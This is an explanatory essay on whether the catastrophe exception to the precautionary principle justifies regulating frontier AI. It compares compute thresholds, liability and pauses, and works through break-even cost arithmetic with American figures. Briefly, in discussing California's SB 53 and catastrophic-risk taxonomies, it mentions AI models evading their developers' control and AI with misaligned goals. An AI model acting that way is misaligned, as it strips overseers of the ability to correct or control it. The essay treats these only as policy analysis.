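# Proportionate measures under a catastrophe exception for frontier AI

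## What does the catastrophe exception concede, and what does it leave open?

The precautionary principle is the view that a serious possible harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone has proved the harm. It is prominent in environmental law and treaties. Its many critics think it blocks useful things and often fails to make anybody safer. But many of them accept that a government may act before the harm is proved if that harm could be enormous or impossible to undo. This concession is the catastrophe exception.

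The exception matters in arguments over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. California and New York have passed laws on the premise that such models could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or could escape their developers' control. If frontier AI falls under the exception, critics of the principle can no longer object to precaution as such, but they can still object to any particular precaution. Possible precautions range from publishing a safety plan to banning the technology.

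### The principle and the complaint against it

The case for acting before proof rests partly on past cases in which regulators waited. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible harms, such as those from asbestos, because nobody had scientifically established the causal link. By the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

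The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of its best-known critics, does not object to the weak ones. His paper *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) gives the example of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. People already apply this reasoning when they buy smoke alarms. The strong versions require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of environmentalists produced in 1998, also requires whoever wants to carry on the activity to prove that it is safe. A bill in Hawaii's legislature proposed writing a strong version into the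 state's regulation of AI. The magazine Reason attacked the bill as a way to kill off new technology.

Sunstein mainly objects that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Every option carries risks, so the principle, taken literally, forbids both an activity and the rule against it. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but delays good drugs for patients who need them. Banning nuclear power prevents reactor accidents but probably means burning more coal.

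Sunstein illustrates this with arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, keeping the old limit of 50 parts per billion would kill more than 100 people a year. The proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But the spending can also cause deaths, since poorer people are less healthy. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death range from $7 million to $50 million, and at the low end $200 million a year means nearly 30 deaths a year. Sunstein does not endorse any of these estimates, but his argument requires only that they be credible. If they are, a regulator who fears the worst on both sides has a reason to tighten the limit and a reason to leave it alone. He argues that the principle seems to give an answer only because people notice risks that are new, vivid or man-made and overlook others.

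Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst at the R Street Institute in Washington, makes a different objection. His essay *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), published on the Technology Liberation Front blog, argues that engineers discover how a technology fails mostly by using it and watching it fail, so a rule that forbids trial and error also prevents people from learning how to make the technology safer. His alternative is "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new things by default and courts and regulators deal with the harm afterwards. This is a good argument for most technologies, but it assumes that people survive the error and can learn from it, which is one way to understand why even Thierer allows an exception.

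### Two versions of the exception

Sunstein (2005), in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, calls his version of the exception the Anti-Catastrophe Principle and applies it to catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, splits the idea in two. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option", paying something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. When a harm could be catastrophic, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

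Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons for regulators to treat catastrophes differently from other harms. First, people sometimes give too little weight to a small chance of an enormous loss. Second, politicians put off precautions that cost money today and bring benefits in the distant future. The third reason is the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where one can put a probability on each outcome, and uncertainty, where one can name the outcomes but not their probabilities.

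A later article by Sunstein, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, extends this reasoning to AI. Sunstein asks whether the chance of AI producing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. He considers it "reasonable to take strong protective measures" when the possible catastrophe is genuine, its probability is unknown and waiting is imprudent, and he lists AI among such cases.

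Thierer's version is narrower. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he accepts precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic", so a harm must meet all five conditions. His 2022 essay joins nearly the same list with "or", so a harm could qualify by being catastrophic alone. He concludes there that autonomous weapons meet the test and that the vast majority of AI technologies do not.

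The two versions differ on probability. Sunstein's exception is for cases where nobody can state the odds, while Thierer's, at least as he put it in the interview, is for cases where the odds are known to be high. An AI catastrophe of unknown likelihood therefore qualifies only under Sunstein's version, which seems to be the more common one. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, writes that scholars of regulation widely accept that uncertainty plus a nontrivial risk of catastrophe may justify precaution, and argues that AI is a prime example.

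The following sections cover what the exception would justify if frontier AI qualified for it. Many people, probably including Thierer, would deny that it does, but that is a separate dispute that these sections do not address.

### Frontier AI, training and compute

A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. In training, a computer processes a huge amount of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

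People in the field use "compute" to mean both the calculation that goes into training a model and the hardware that does it. They measure the calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) uses this measure to define a frontier model. According to the statute's text in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need about three billion years to do that many. A foundation model is one that learned from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks.

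Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law's heavier duties, which apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

People who agree that AI could be catastrophic may have very different events in mind. SB 53 sets a low bar, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Brookings describes the casualty threshold as more than 50 deaths, but the statute also counts serious injuries, so an incident that kills nobody can qualify.

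The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information the public can already get elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model working with other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

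The threshold of 50 people is a drafting choice. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of the bill puts it at more than 100 people, and by September 2025 the Assembly's analysis puts it at more than 50. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, changed in the same way. It at first referred to "critical harm" to 100 or more people. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act uses California's term "catastrophic risk" and California's figure.

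Companies and scholars often mean something much larger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Tokson writes about human extinction, which would kill about eight billion people, roughly 160 million times California's threshold.

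The harms differ in kind as well as in size. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) examines six commonly discussed catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical risk. Gradual loss of control might never produce the "single incident" that SB 53 requires, however badly it ended. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully list the events that matter for frontier AI, so a longer list of harms might not help.

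These differences affect which measures are justified. After an accident that injures 60 people, the victims can sue, an insurer can pay and engineers can find out what went wrong. That is roughly the system Thierer prefers, but it can't work after an extinction because nobody would be left to sue or be compensated. A measure that would be far too expensive as protection against one 60-person accident might also be cheap as protection against human extinction, provided it really lowered the chance of that. Agreement that AI is "catastrophic" in the Californian sense is therefore not enough to support measures that only extinction could justify.

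### Permission without a dose

Even once the harm is specified, the exception establishes when precaution is acceptable but leaves largely open how much is warranted and what kind. Thierer concedes only "some sort of variant" of the precautionary principle and calls proportionality crucial. Sunstein's two principles of 2006 could lead to quite different policies. The first, keeping the option to stop AI later, might involve inspection powers and a duty to report accidents, while the second, taking special precautions against the worst case, might mean stopping now.

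Tokson's argument shows how little the exception determines which measure to adopt. He relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and the worst outcome he considers is extinction. Yet he supports SB 1047, an earlier California bill that aimed to impose basic safety requirements on frontier developers, and he calls such laws a small step in the right direction. Someone else could apply the same rule to the same fear and call for a worldwide ban. Choosing between them requires evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of each, which the exception does not provide.

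The original objection that there are risks on every side still applies within the exception. Sunstein warned in 2006 that eliminating a worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves. In the later article, he adds that eliminating the worst cases of AI would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle, which show how hard it is to reconcile the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. So a measure needs its own justification. It has to be proportionate, meaning that the risk it removes justifies its burdens and that no less burdensome measure could replace it.

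The proposals for frontier AI fall into five families, here in rough order from the least to the most restrictive.

- Targeted safeguards deal with particular dangers: a developer tests a model for help with biological weapons, say, or guards its weights against theft.
- Compute thresholds are legal triggers, which place duties on a developer once the training of a model uses more than a set number of FLOP.
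- Liability and insurance leave developers free to build, but make them pay for the harm they cause or buy cover against it.
- Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.
- Pauses and bans stop the training of more capable models, either for a time or, under a moratorium that a law or treaty imposes, until developers meet certain conditions or with no end date at all.

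The order is only rough because much depends on the details. A compute threshold restricts nobody until a legislature attaches duties to it, and a large enough bill for damages could close a company, just as a ban could.

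## What must a measure show before the exception permits it?

Scholars who accept the catastrophe exception still disagree about how much a regulator must show before relying on it. Some want evidence that a precaution's benefits exceed its costs. Others would settle for evidence that no cheaper measure would achieve the same goal, or that a small expense now would preserve the government's ability to act later. The choice of test matters because the same AI rule can pass one and fail another.

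Suppose a regulator wants to forbid companies from releasing a frontier model until outside testers have checked whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The testing costs money and delays a useful product, but the rule might prevent an attack whose probability nobody can state with confidence. How strong must the case for this rule be?

### Full cost-benefit justification

The strictest standard would require an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The regulator would estimate all the rule's costs and benefits, weight each outcome by its probability, and go ahead only if the benefits were larger. This is the strict form of the cost-justification requirement, which demands that regulators show a precaution is worth its costs. For the testing rule, they would need figures for the chance of an attack with and without the tests, the number of deaths, and the value of what the delayed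 models would have done in the meantime.

The legal scholar John McGinnis thinks regulation aimed at existential risk from AI clearly fails. He argues in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) that regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous, partly because the dangers are neither imminent nor probable. Their rules would therefore hold back harmless work, whose benefits are much more certain than the risks. He also thinks national rules might strengthen rogue nations and that nobody could verify an international ban. He would postpone regulation until regulators know more, and meanwhile subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, which would also build knowledge about the dangers.

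The chapter came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and "not imminent" was a judgment about AI at that time. That judgment has aged less well than the point about identifying dangerous research, which does not depend on the date and is a good objection to any rule that sorts research by topic. The point has less force against the testing rule, because the testers examine what a finished model can do and don't have to guess which line of research leads to disaster.

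Cost-benefit analysis can also favor restricting a technology, because a small probability of an enormous loss can still amount to a large expected loss. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to make the case for preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They contrast this with an argument from longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to the very long-run future. That argument implies that governments should reduce existential risk even at extreme cost to people alive now, and Shulman and Thornley say democratic governments can't base policy on it. Supporters of strong AI rules therefore don't need to oppose a strict cost-benefit test in principle, though the numbers it requires are hard to find.

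### How an American agency could defend an uncertain rule

American federal agencies face this difficulty routinely. They analyze proposed regulations under Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's budget office. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a paper for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), proposes amending the circular to cover catastrophes, meaning threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. An agency would first do a numerical cost-benefit analysis and then make a separate case for the rule in words.

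Phillips-Robins argues that people can assign probabilities to even very uncertain risks. The argument comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that people's choices reveal the probabilities they deny having. Someone who says nobody can put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway tomorrow may still take the subway to work, which makes sense only if they think an attack is very unlikely. Similarly, a regulator that does nothing about AI is betting that the risk is too small to justify acting. Phillips-Robins concludes that since the regulator can't avoid betting, it should make its estimate openly and try to improve it.

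But the numbers can be misleading, and the paper gives two reasons. The first is "fat tails", meaning that extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would predict. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 was 50.3%, while a bell curve with the same average and spread would have given a maximum of about 16%. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the tail is fat enough, standard economic assumptions can make the expected loss from a catastrophe infinite, which would imply spending nearly all of a society's income to prevent it. Phillips-Robins replies that the loss is finite because extinction limits how bad things can get. But then the result depends heavily on the value the analyst puts on extinction.

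The second problem is that a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion, and other estimates are much higher. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that would collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. If extinction is bad enough, that suggestion alone might seem to justify banning accelerators.

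Phillips-Robins thinks regulators can usually avoid this conclusion by asking what similar policies have achieved in the past and giving less weight to shakier new estimates. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may well be right, but a claim that it will save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. Longshots are sometimes worth taking, but the agency should be able to defend them on more than the size of the possible benefit.

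An agency defending the testing rule this way might give a range of estimates and explain how a model could help an attacker, why the tests would probably detect that, and why companies would not test enough unless required to. It would have to describe a mechanism like this and could not rely only on how terrible extinction would be.

Circular A-4 applies only to rulemaking by federal agencies. Congress and state legislatures don't have to follow it, so California could pass SB 53 without the analysis it calls for.

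### Expected value, insurance and the worst case

Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle has several versions. The mildest is proper cost-benefit analysis, in which regulators consider the expected value of a catastrophe (its size multiplied by its probability) instead of ignoring the catastrophe because it is unlikely. A stronger version adds a margin of safety, which works like fire insurance. Most homeowners pay more in premiums than they ever get back, but the policy is still reasonable because losing the house would be so bad. On this version, the testing rule could cost somewhat more than the damage it prevents on average.

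The strongest version is maximin. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, since it is likely to make people worse off. But he describes four situations in which it is attractive, any one of which is enough:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that preventing them may be worth the cost in expected value.
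3. The distribution has a fat tail of a particular kind, in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
4. Regulators face Knightian uncertainty and have no probabilities to work with.

Maximin adds nothing in the first two situations, because conventional cost-benefit analysis may recommend the same precautions. It goes beyond cost-benefit analysis only in the third and fourth, where Sunstein worries about precautions that are very costly or that sacrifice very large gains. He also warns about losing "miracles", his word for technologies with a low or unknown chance of an extraordinarily high payoff. A regulator who considers only the worst case will overlook these possible gains.

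His later article on Knightian uncertainty considers where the rule comes from. The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin was plausible when three conditions all hold: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the risky option. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the threat has to be realistic. He gives the example of choosing between two gambles with unknown odds. The first pays $100 or gets you shot, and the second pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Most people would take the second.

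Sunstein objects to the second condition. Gains are easy to give up if nobody cares about them, but in real policy disputes, including those over AI, people usually care about them a great deal. He therefore replaces the condition with a rough comparison between how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much a society loses by avoiding it. In one of his examples, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million a year, with unknown odds. Maximin would ban it, which seems silly when society could easily absorb the loss.

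The rule can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces as many as 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and an equal number of lesser but still serious hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends heavily on even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to happen.

He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case, the possible gains do not differ hugely, and following it does not cause extremely large losses. Whether AI fits that description depends on the precaution. The testing rule would sacrifice little, so fear of a catastrophe could support it even without estimates of probability. A permanent ban on frontier models would sacrifice a great deal, so the same fear is a weaker argument for it.

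Tokson is more enthusiastic about maximin. He argues that regulators should adopt a rule that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe without waiting until its costs and benefits are easier to measure. But he also argues that people can estimate the chance of extinction from AI by multiplying three probabilities: that researchers build AI that surpasses humans in general, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that a species dies out when a more capable one displaces it. This is in tension with his case for maximin, because better estimates leave less uncertainty in Knight's sense, and so less reason to ignore probabilities and look only at the worst case. He allows that a rule could be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it impedes outweigh the uncertain harms, so he may be closer to ordinary weighing of costs and benefits than the term "maximin" suggests.

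Phillips-Robins raises a more practical objection. Every policy open to an official facing a possible pandemic leaves some chance of disaster, and maximin gives no way to choose among them. The testing rule has the same problem, because testers can miss something and someone can steal the weights. The regulator needs to know how much each option lowers the probability of disaster, and maximin was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

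### The least costly means to the end

A weaker form of the cost-justification requirement takes the goal as given and requires only that the measure be the cheapest way to reach it. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) defend this version against McGinnis in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, which argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They distinguish cost-effectiveness from cost-benefit analysis. The Rio Declaration refers to "cost-effective measures", and the United Nations climate convention calls for global benefits "at the lowest possible cost", but neither phrase requires a government to prove that the benefits exceed the costs.

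They also cite Sunstein, who wrote in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that regulators should choose "the least costly means of achieving their ends". They read him as asking for nothing more when a catastrophe is possible. Under this test, a defender of the testing rule would have to show, for example, that tests by the company's own staff would not give the same protection for less money, but nobody would have to put a price on the attack.

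Druzin and colleagues are right that the two demands differ, but they seem to portray Sunstein as more permissive than he now is. In *Maximin* and the later article, he wants regulators to compare the gains and losses from a precaution, even if only roughly.

The bigger problem with the least-cost test is that whoever sets the goal largely decides which measures pass. If the goal is that companies look for known dangers before release, a few weeks of testing may be enough. If the goal is to eliminate any chance of extinction from AI, the least costly way to reach it may be a permanent worldwide ban, which would then pass however much it cost. So the test is useful for comparing measures with the same goal, but not for judging whether that goal is reasonable.

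McGinnis also objects that there is no consensus that AI poses an existential risk. Druzin and colleagues have a good legal answer to this. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. That ruling concerns whether trade law allows a measure, not whether the measure is a good idea.

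They go further on the burden of proof, suggesting that states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the potential adverse effects, including any existential threat. They concede that reversing the burden this way lacks enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to read a precautionary approach as reversing the burden in a 2010 case about pulp mills on the River Uruguay. A developer could also probably never "fully" understand the effects of a model that millions of people use for different things. This requirement would be much harsher in practice than a duty to choose the cheapest safeguard.

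### Proportionality in European law

The European Union has tried to combine these demands. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes the task as balancing the freedom of individuals and companies against the need to protect health and the environment. According to the European Commission's press release, a precautionary measure should meet five criteria:

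- It is proportionate to the chosen level of protection.
- It does not discriminate between the parties it applies to.
- It fits with what the authorities have already done in similar cases.
- Officials have looked at what both action and inaction might gain and cost.
- Officials review it when new scientific data come in.

The measures may also assign responsibility for producing the scientific evidence that a full risk assessment needs.

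"Proportionate" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, because a measure only has to fit the level of protection the authorities have chosen. They can choose a very high level, so the first criterion has the same weakness as the least-cost test. The fourth criterion helps to correct this by requiring officials to consider costs and benefits too, though they do not have to express all of them in money. According to the Commission's summary, in emfs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle*, officials should do an economic cost-benefit analysis only "where appropriate and feasible". Druzin and colleagues cite a decision in which an EU court went further and told authorities to give health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests.

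Under the last criterion, the Commission would keep a precaution only while the scientific data remain incomplete or inconclusive and the risk still seems too high to impose on society. The testing rule could meet these criteria fairly easily if it applied to European and foreign developers alike, resembled the precautions that already apply to comparable dangers, and came up for review. Developers could be responsible for producing the evidence, and if several generations of models gave attackers no real help, the regulator would have a reason to relax the rule.

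### Paying to keep an option open

Sunstein's option principle for irreversible harms is the least demanding test. It requires a measure to preserve a useful choice without imposing an unreasonable burden, but not to prevent the catastrophe itself.

Charlie Bullock and Christoph Winter of LawAI call their AI version of this idea "radical optionality". Governments would avoid overregulation in the short term while building up the staff, information and legal powers to regulate very advanced AI competently if it arrives. The aim of Bullock and Winter's essay is "preserving democratic governments’ ability to make good decisions" as circumstances change (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 456*). Bullock (2026) presents the approach as an alternative both to voluntary standards and to heavy restrictions that last until developers prove their systems safe.

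*Radical Optionality* also disputes the assumption that safer AI requires slower progress, and argues that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. If so, those policies would pass almost any test. Two plausible candidates seem to be a duty to report to the government the results of testing AI models for biological-weapons risk, and hiring people who understand the reports. A mandatory delay before release fits less well, since the essay's strategy is meant to avoid heavy restrictions until the need for them is clear.

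Bullock and Winter agree with McGinnis that governments should avoid restricting AI before they know enough, but they think governments should start preparing now. The Institute for Law & AI's *Radical Optionality*, a post introducing the essay, argues that building the capacity to govern future AI will take years, so a government that starts only once that AI exists will be too late.

The option to intervene later is valuable only if the government can tell when to use it, and then does. Inspectors might recognize a dangerous model in time, but if the first unmistakable sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, the option will have been useless. This is the main reason someone might accept the argument for options and still want restrictions now.

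### Objections to demanding cost justification

Some people think that asking for cost justification, especially in its strict form, biases decisions against precaution. A company can state what it pays its testers and how much revenue it loses to a delay, but nobody can identify the attack that did not happen. Phillips-Robins gives examples of official analyses that omit catastrophes, which in effect counts them as zero. Some of the climate models that the US government used to estimate the cost of carbon left out extreme outcomes, and as of 2022 no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of regulating AI with hostile or misaligned goals.

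Skeptics can answer that the benefits of AI are hard to count too. If a delayed model would have found a cure, nobody will ever know which patients it would have saved. This is Sunstein's point about miracles, and it is fair. It shows that the objector noticed only one of two quantities that are hard to count, but the two don't cancel out just because neither has been estimated. The sensible response is to estimate both, with wide ranges if necessary.

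The other objection is that a government that waits for better evidence may not be able to correct its mistake after a catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues compare AI with climate change. In 1991, when the evidence on global warming was weaker than it is now, Vanuatu's ambassador Robert van Lierop said small island states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us."

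By contrast, Dean Ball, a former White House staffer and co-author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, defends waiting. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive". He holds this view even though he thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years and that the use of AI in bioweapons research is obviously a real threat. McGinnis defends waiting for a different reason, arguing that regulators who act early know too little to aim their rules well.

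The 2003 version of Circular A-4 suggests that an agency short of data might defer a decision until after further study, but warns that deferral has costs. In principle the agency should compare those costs with the benefits of further study. But Sunstein points out that the lack of information that makes an agency want to wait also makes the costs of waiting hard to calculate.

The strength of the argument from irreversibility depends on the harm. A government could still react after a biological attack, though only after terrible losses, but it could not react after extinction. The argument is therefore strongest for the worst harms, whose probability is also the hardest to estimate.

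### When precaution is itself dangerous

A countervailing risk is a risk that a precaution creates or increases. Unlike a cost such as a delayed product, it can be the same kind of harm that the precaution was meant to prevent. Phillips-Robins gives the example of research on new pathogens, which might provide the tools to stop the next pandemic or might start it. Missile defense could make a nuclear war less deadly or set off an escalation that leads to one. Critics of a pause in AI development say it could let less careful rivals take the lead.

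When either adopting a rule or forgoing it could lead to catastrophe, the regulator has to ask which catastrophe is more likely and how much each option changes the odds. Claims about the risks a rule would create need evidence too, because people can imagine almost any rule backfiring. A critic who demands a demonstrated danger from AI before accepting a rule can't fairly reject the rule because of a purely speculative danger.

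### Five questions for any measure

The disagreements between these authors are real, but most of their tests come down to some combination of five questions.

1. How much risk does the measure remove? The size of the catastrophe doesn't answer this. There has to be some reason to think that the measure makes the catastrophe less likely or less severe, which is why Phillips-Robins wants an explanation in words as well as a number.
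2. Could something cheaper do the same? This is the least controversial of the five, since even Druzin and colleagues accept it. The alternatives have to offer about the same protection for the comparison to be fair.
3. Is the reduction worth the cost? McGinnis would insist on this, Druzin and colleagues would not, and Sunstein would accept a rough answer. A rough answer is probably good enough for a cheap measure, but a measure that gives up a large part of what AI could offer needs a much better one.
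4. Does it create another catastrophic risk? If so, its defenders have to compare the two risks, and can't appeal to the worst case on one side only.
5. Can it be revised as evidence arrives? A rule with a review date does less damage if it turns out to be a mistake. The same applies to a decision not to regulate, which is easier to reverse if the government has already built up the information and powers it would need.

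## How large a cost can the risk justify?

Cost-benefit analysis of a precaution against catastrophe essentially divides the cost of the measure by the size of the catastrophe. A society can use this division to calculate how much more it can sensibly spend to guard against human extinction than against the smallest events that California's law calls catastrophic.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a catastrophe would cost society L dollars, counting deaths as well as damage, and has a probability p. The expected loss is p × L. A measure that costs C dollars lowers the probability to q, so the expected loss falls to q × L. The benefit is the difference between the two, and the measure pays when

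(p − q) × L > C, which is the same as p − q > C/L.

The break-even risk reduction is C/L, the cost of the measure divided by the loss from the catastrophe. A measure is worth its cost if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than this. If a measure costs $1 million and the catastrophe would cost $1 billion, the measure has to cut the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000.

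The right-hand side does not contain p. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% and someone who thinks it is 40% can therefore agree on how much a measure must reduce that chance to justify its cost. This helps when, as Sunstein says, nobody has a good basis for choosing between such figures. But p still sets a limit, because a measure can't remove more risk than there is. If the break-even cut is 0.1 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe is only 0.05%, the measure would not justify its cost even if it worked perfectly.

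### An example with American figures

The calculation needs figures for national output, population and the value of a life. *National Debt Surpasses 100% of GDP* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the US government's debt of $32.2 trillion slightly exceeded the country's output in the fiscal year that ended in September, so annual output is about $32 trillion. The population was nearly 342 million in 2025, according to census estimates in Fortune (2026).

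American agencies value lives using the "value of a statistical life", which measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not what any particular person is worth. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. Economists estimate the figure from surveys or from people's behavior, and Shulman and Thornley note that American agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that employers pay for dangerous jobs.

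The figure is partly a convention, and it is disputed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, but the economist Kip Viscusi commented that the proposal had "no sound rationale", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

At $14.2 million each, the deaths of all 342 million Americans would be a loss of about $4.9 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). A measure that costs 1% of a year's output, or $320 billion, would break even if it cut the probability of that loss by about 0.0066 percentage points, or 1 in 15,000.

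A loss of $4.9 quadrillion is about 150 years of American output, so nobody could pay it. The figure makes sense only as an exchange rate between money and small changes in risk, but the change here is small. A cost of $320 billion is about $940 per American, so the question is whether a typical American should pay $940 to avoid a 1-in-15,000 chance of death. Studies of the value of a statistical life examine trades of roughly this size, so the calculation is less unusual than a figure in the quadrillions makes it seem. The calculation would be much less reliable for a measure that supposedly removed a 50% chance of extinction.

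The same $320 billion measure could never be justified by the risk of a single $1 billion incident, roughly the property-damage threshold in SB 53. Even if the incident were otherwise certain and the measure were sure to prevent it, society would spend $320 billion to save $1 billion. The measure would have to prevent more than 320 such incidents to be worthwhile.

The break-even cut also depends on the cost of the measure, so a cheap measure can be worthwhile against much smaller harms:

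| Catastrophe | Loss | Break-even cut, $320 billion measure | Break-even cut, $100 million measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One $1 billion incident | $1 billion | Impossible | 10 points |
| 10,000 American deaths | $142 billion | Impossible | 0.07 points |
| 1 million American deaths | $14.2 trillion | 2.3 points | 0.0007 points |
| Death of every American | $4.9 quadrillion | 0.0066 points | 0.000002 points |

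OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths would put the company's own policy somewhere near the second row.

A politician can't defend a measure costing 1% of output just by pointing out that AI meets California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Likewise, a critic who shows that a rule costs too much as protection against $1 billion cyberattacks hasn't shown that it costs too much overall if it also makes extinction slightly less likely.

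The bottom row counts only Americans alive today. Including foreigners or future generations would make the loss larger and the break-even cut smaller still.

### Yearly costs and cheaper alternatives

The costs and the risk have to be measured over the same period. Posner (2006) makes this point about tsunamis in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*. Warning sirens and better emergency services would have saved many of the people who died in the Indian Ocean tsunami, probably for less than the average expected losses from tsunamis. Moving everybody away from the coast would have saved more people, but probably wouldn't have been worth the cost except in the most vulnerable or least valuable areas. People who leave the coast lose the use of it every year, so that yearly loss should be compared with the tsunami losses expected in one year, not with the total damage from a tsunami that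 may not come for centuries.

If the $320 billion measure has to continue for ten years, it costs $3.2 trillion and needs to cut the risk over the decade by about 0.066 points. Discounting can increase the required reduction further, because analysts usually value a future benefit less than the same benefit now. At 7% a year, the highest rate Shulman and Thornley use, a benefit that arrives after ten years is worth about half as much as one that arrives today.

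A measure can also be better than doing nothing and still be a poor choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule costs $10 billion and cuts the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, while a broad restriction on AI costs $2 trillion and cuts it by 0.06 points. With the American figures, the restriction passes the break-even test on its own, since it needs to cut the risk by only 0.041 points. But it costs $1.99 trillion more than the safety rule and removes only 0.01 points more risk, which is worth about $490 billion, so the safety rule is the better choice. A large L makes many measures look worthwhile at once, so a regulator has to compare them with one another as well as with inaction.

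### Jones on spending against extinction

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and that many experts think the danger from AI is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that comes to between 5% and 10% of income annually. But this would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk.

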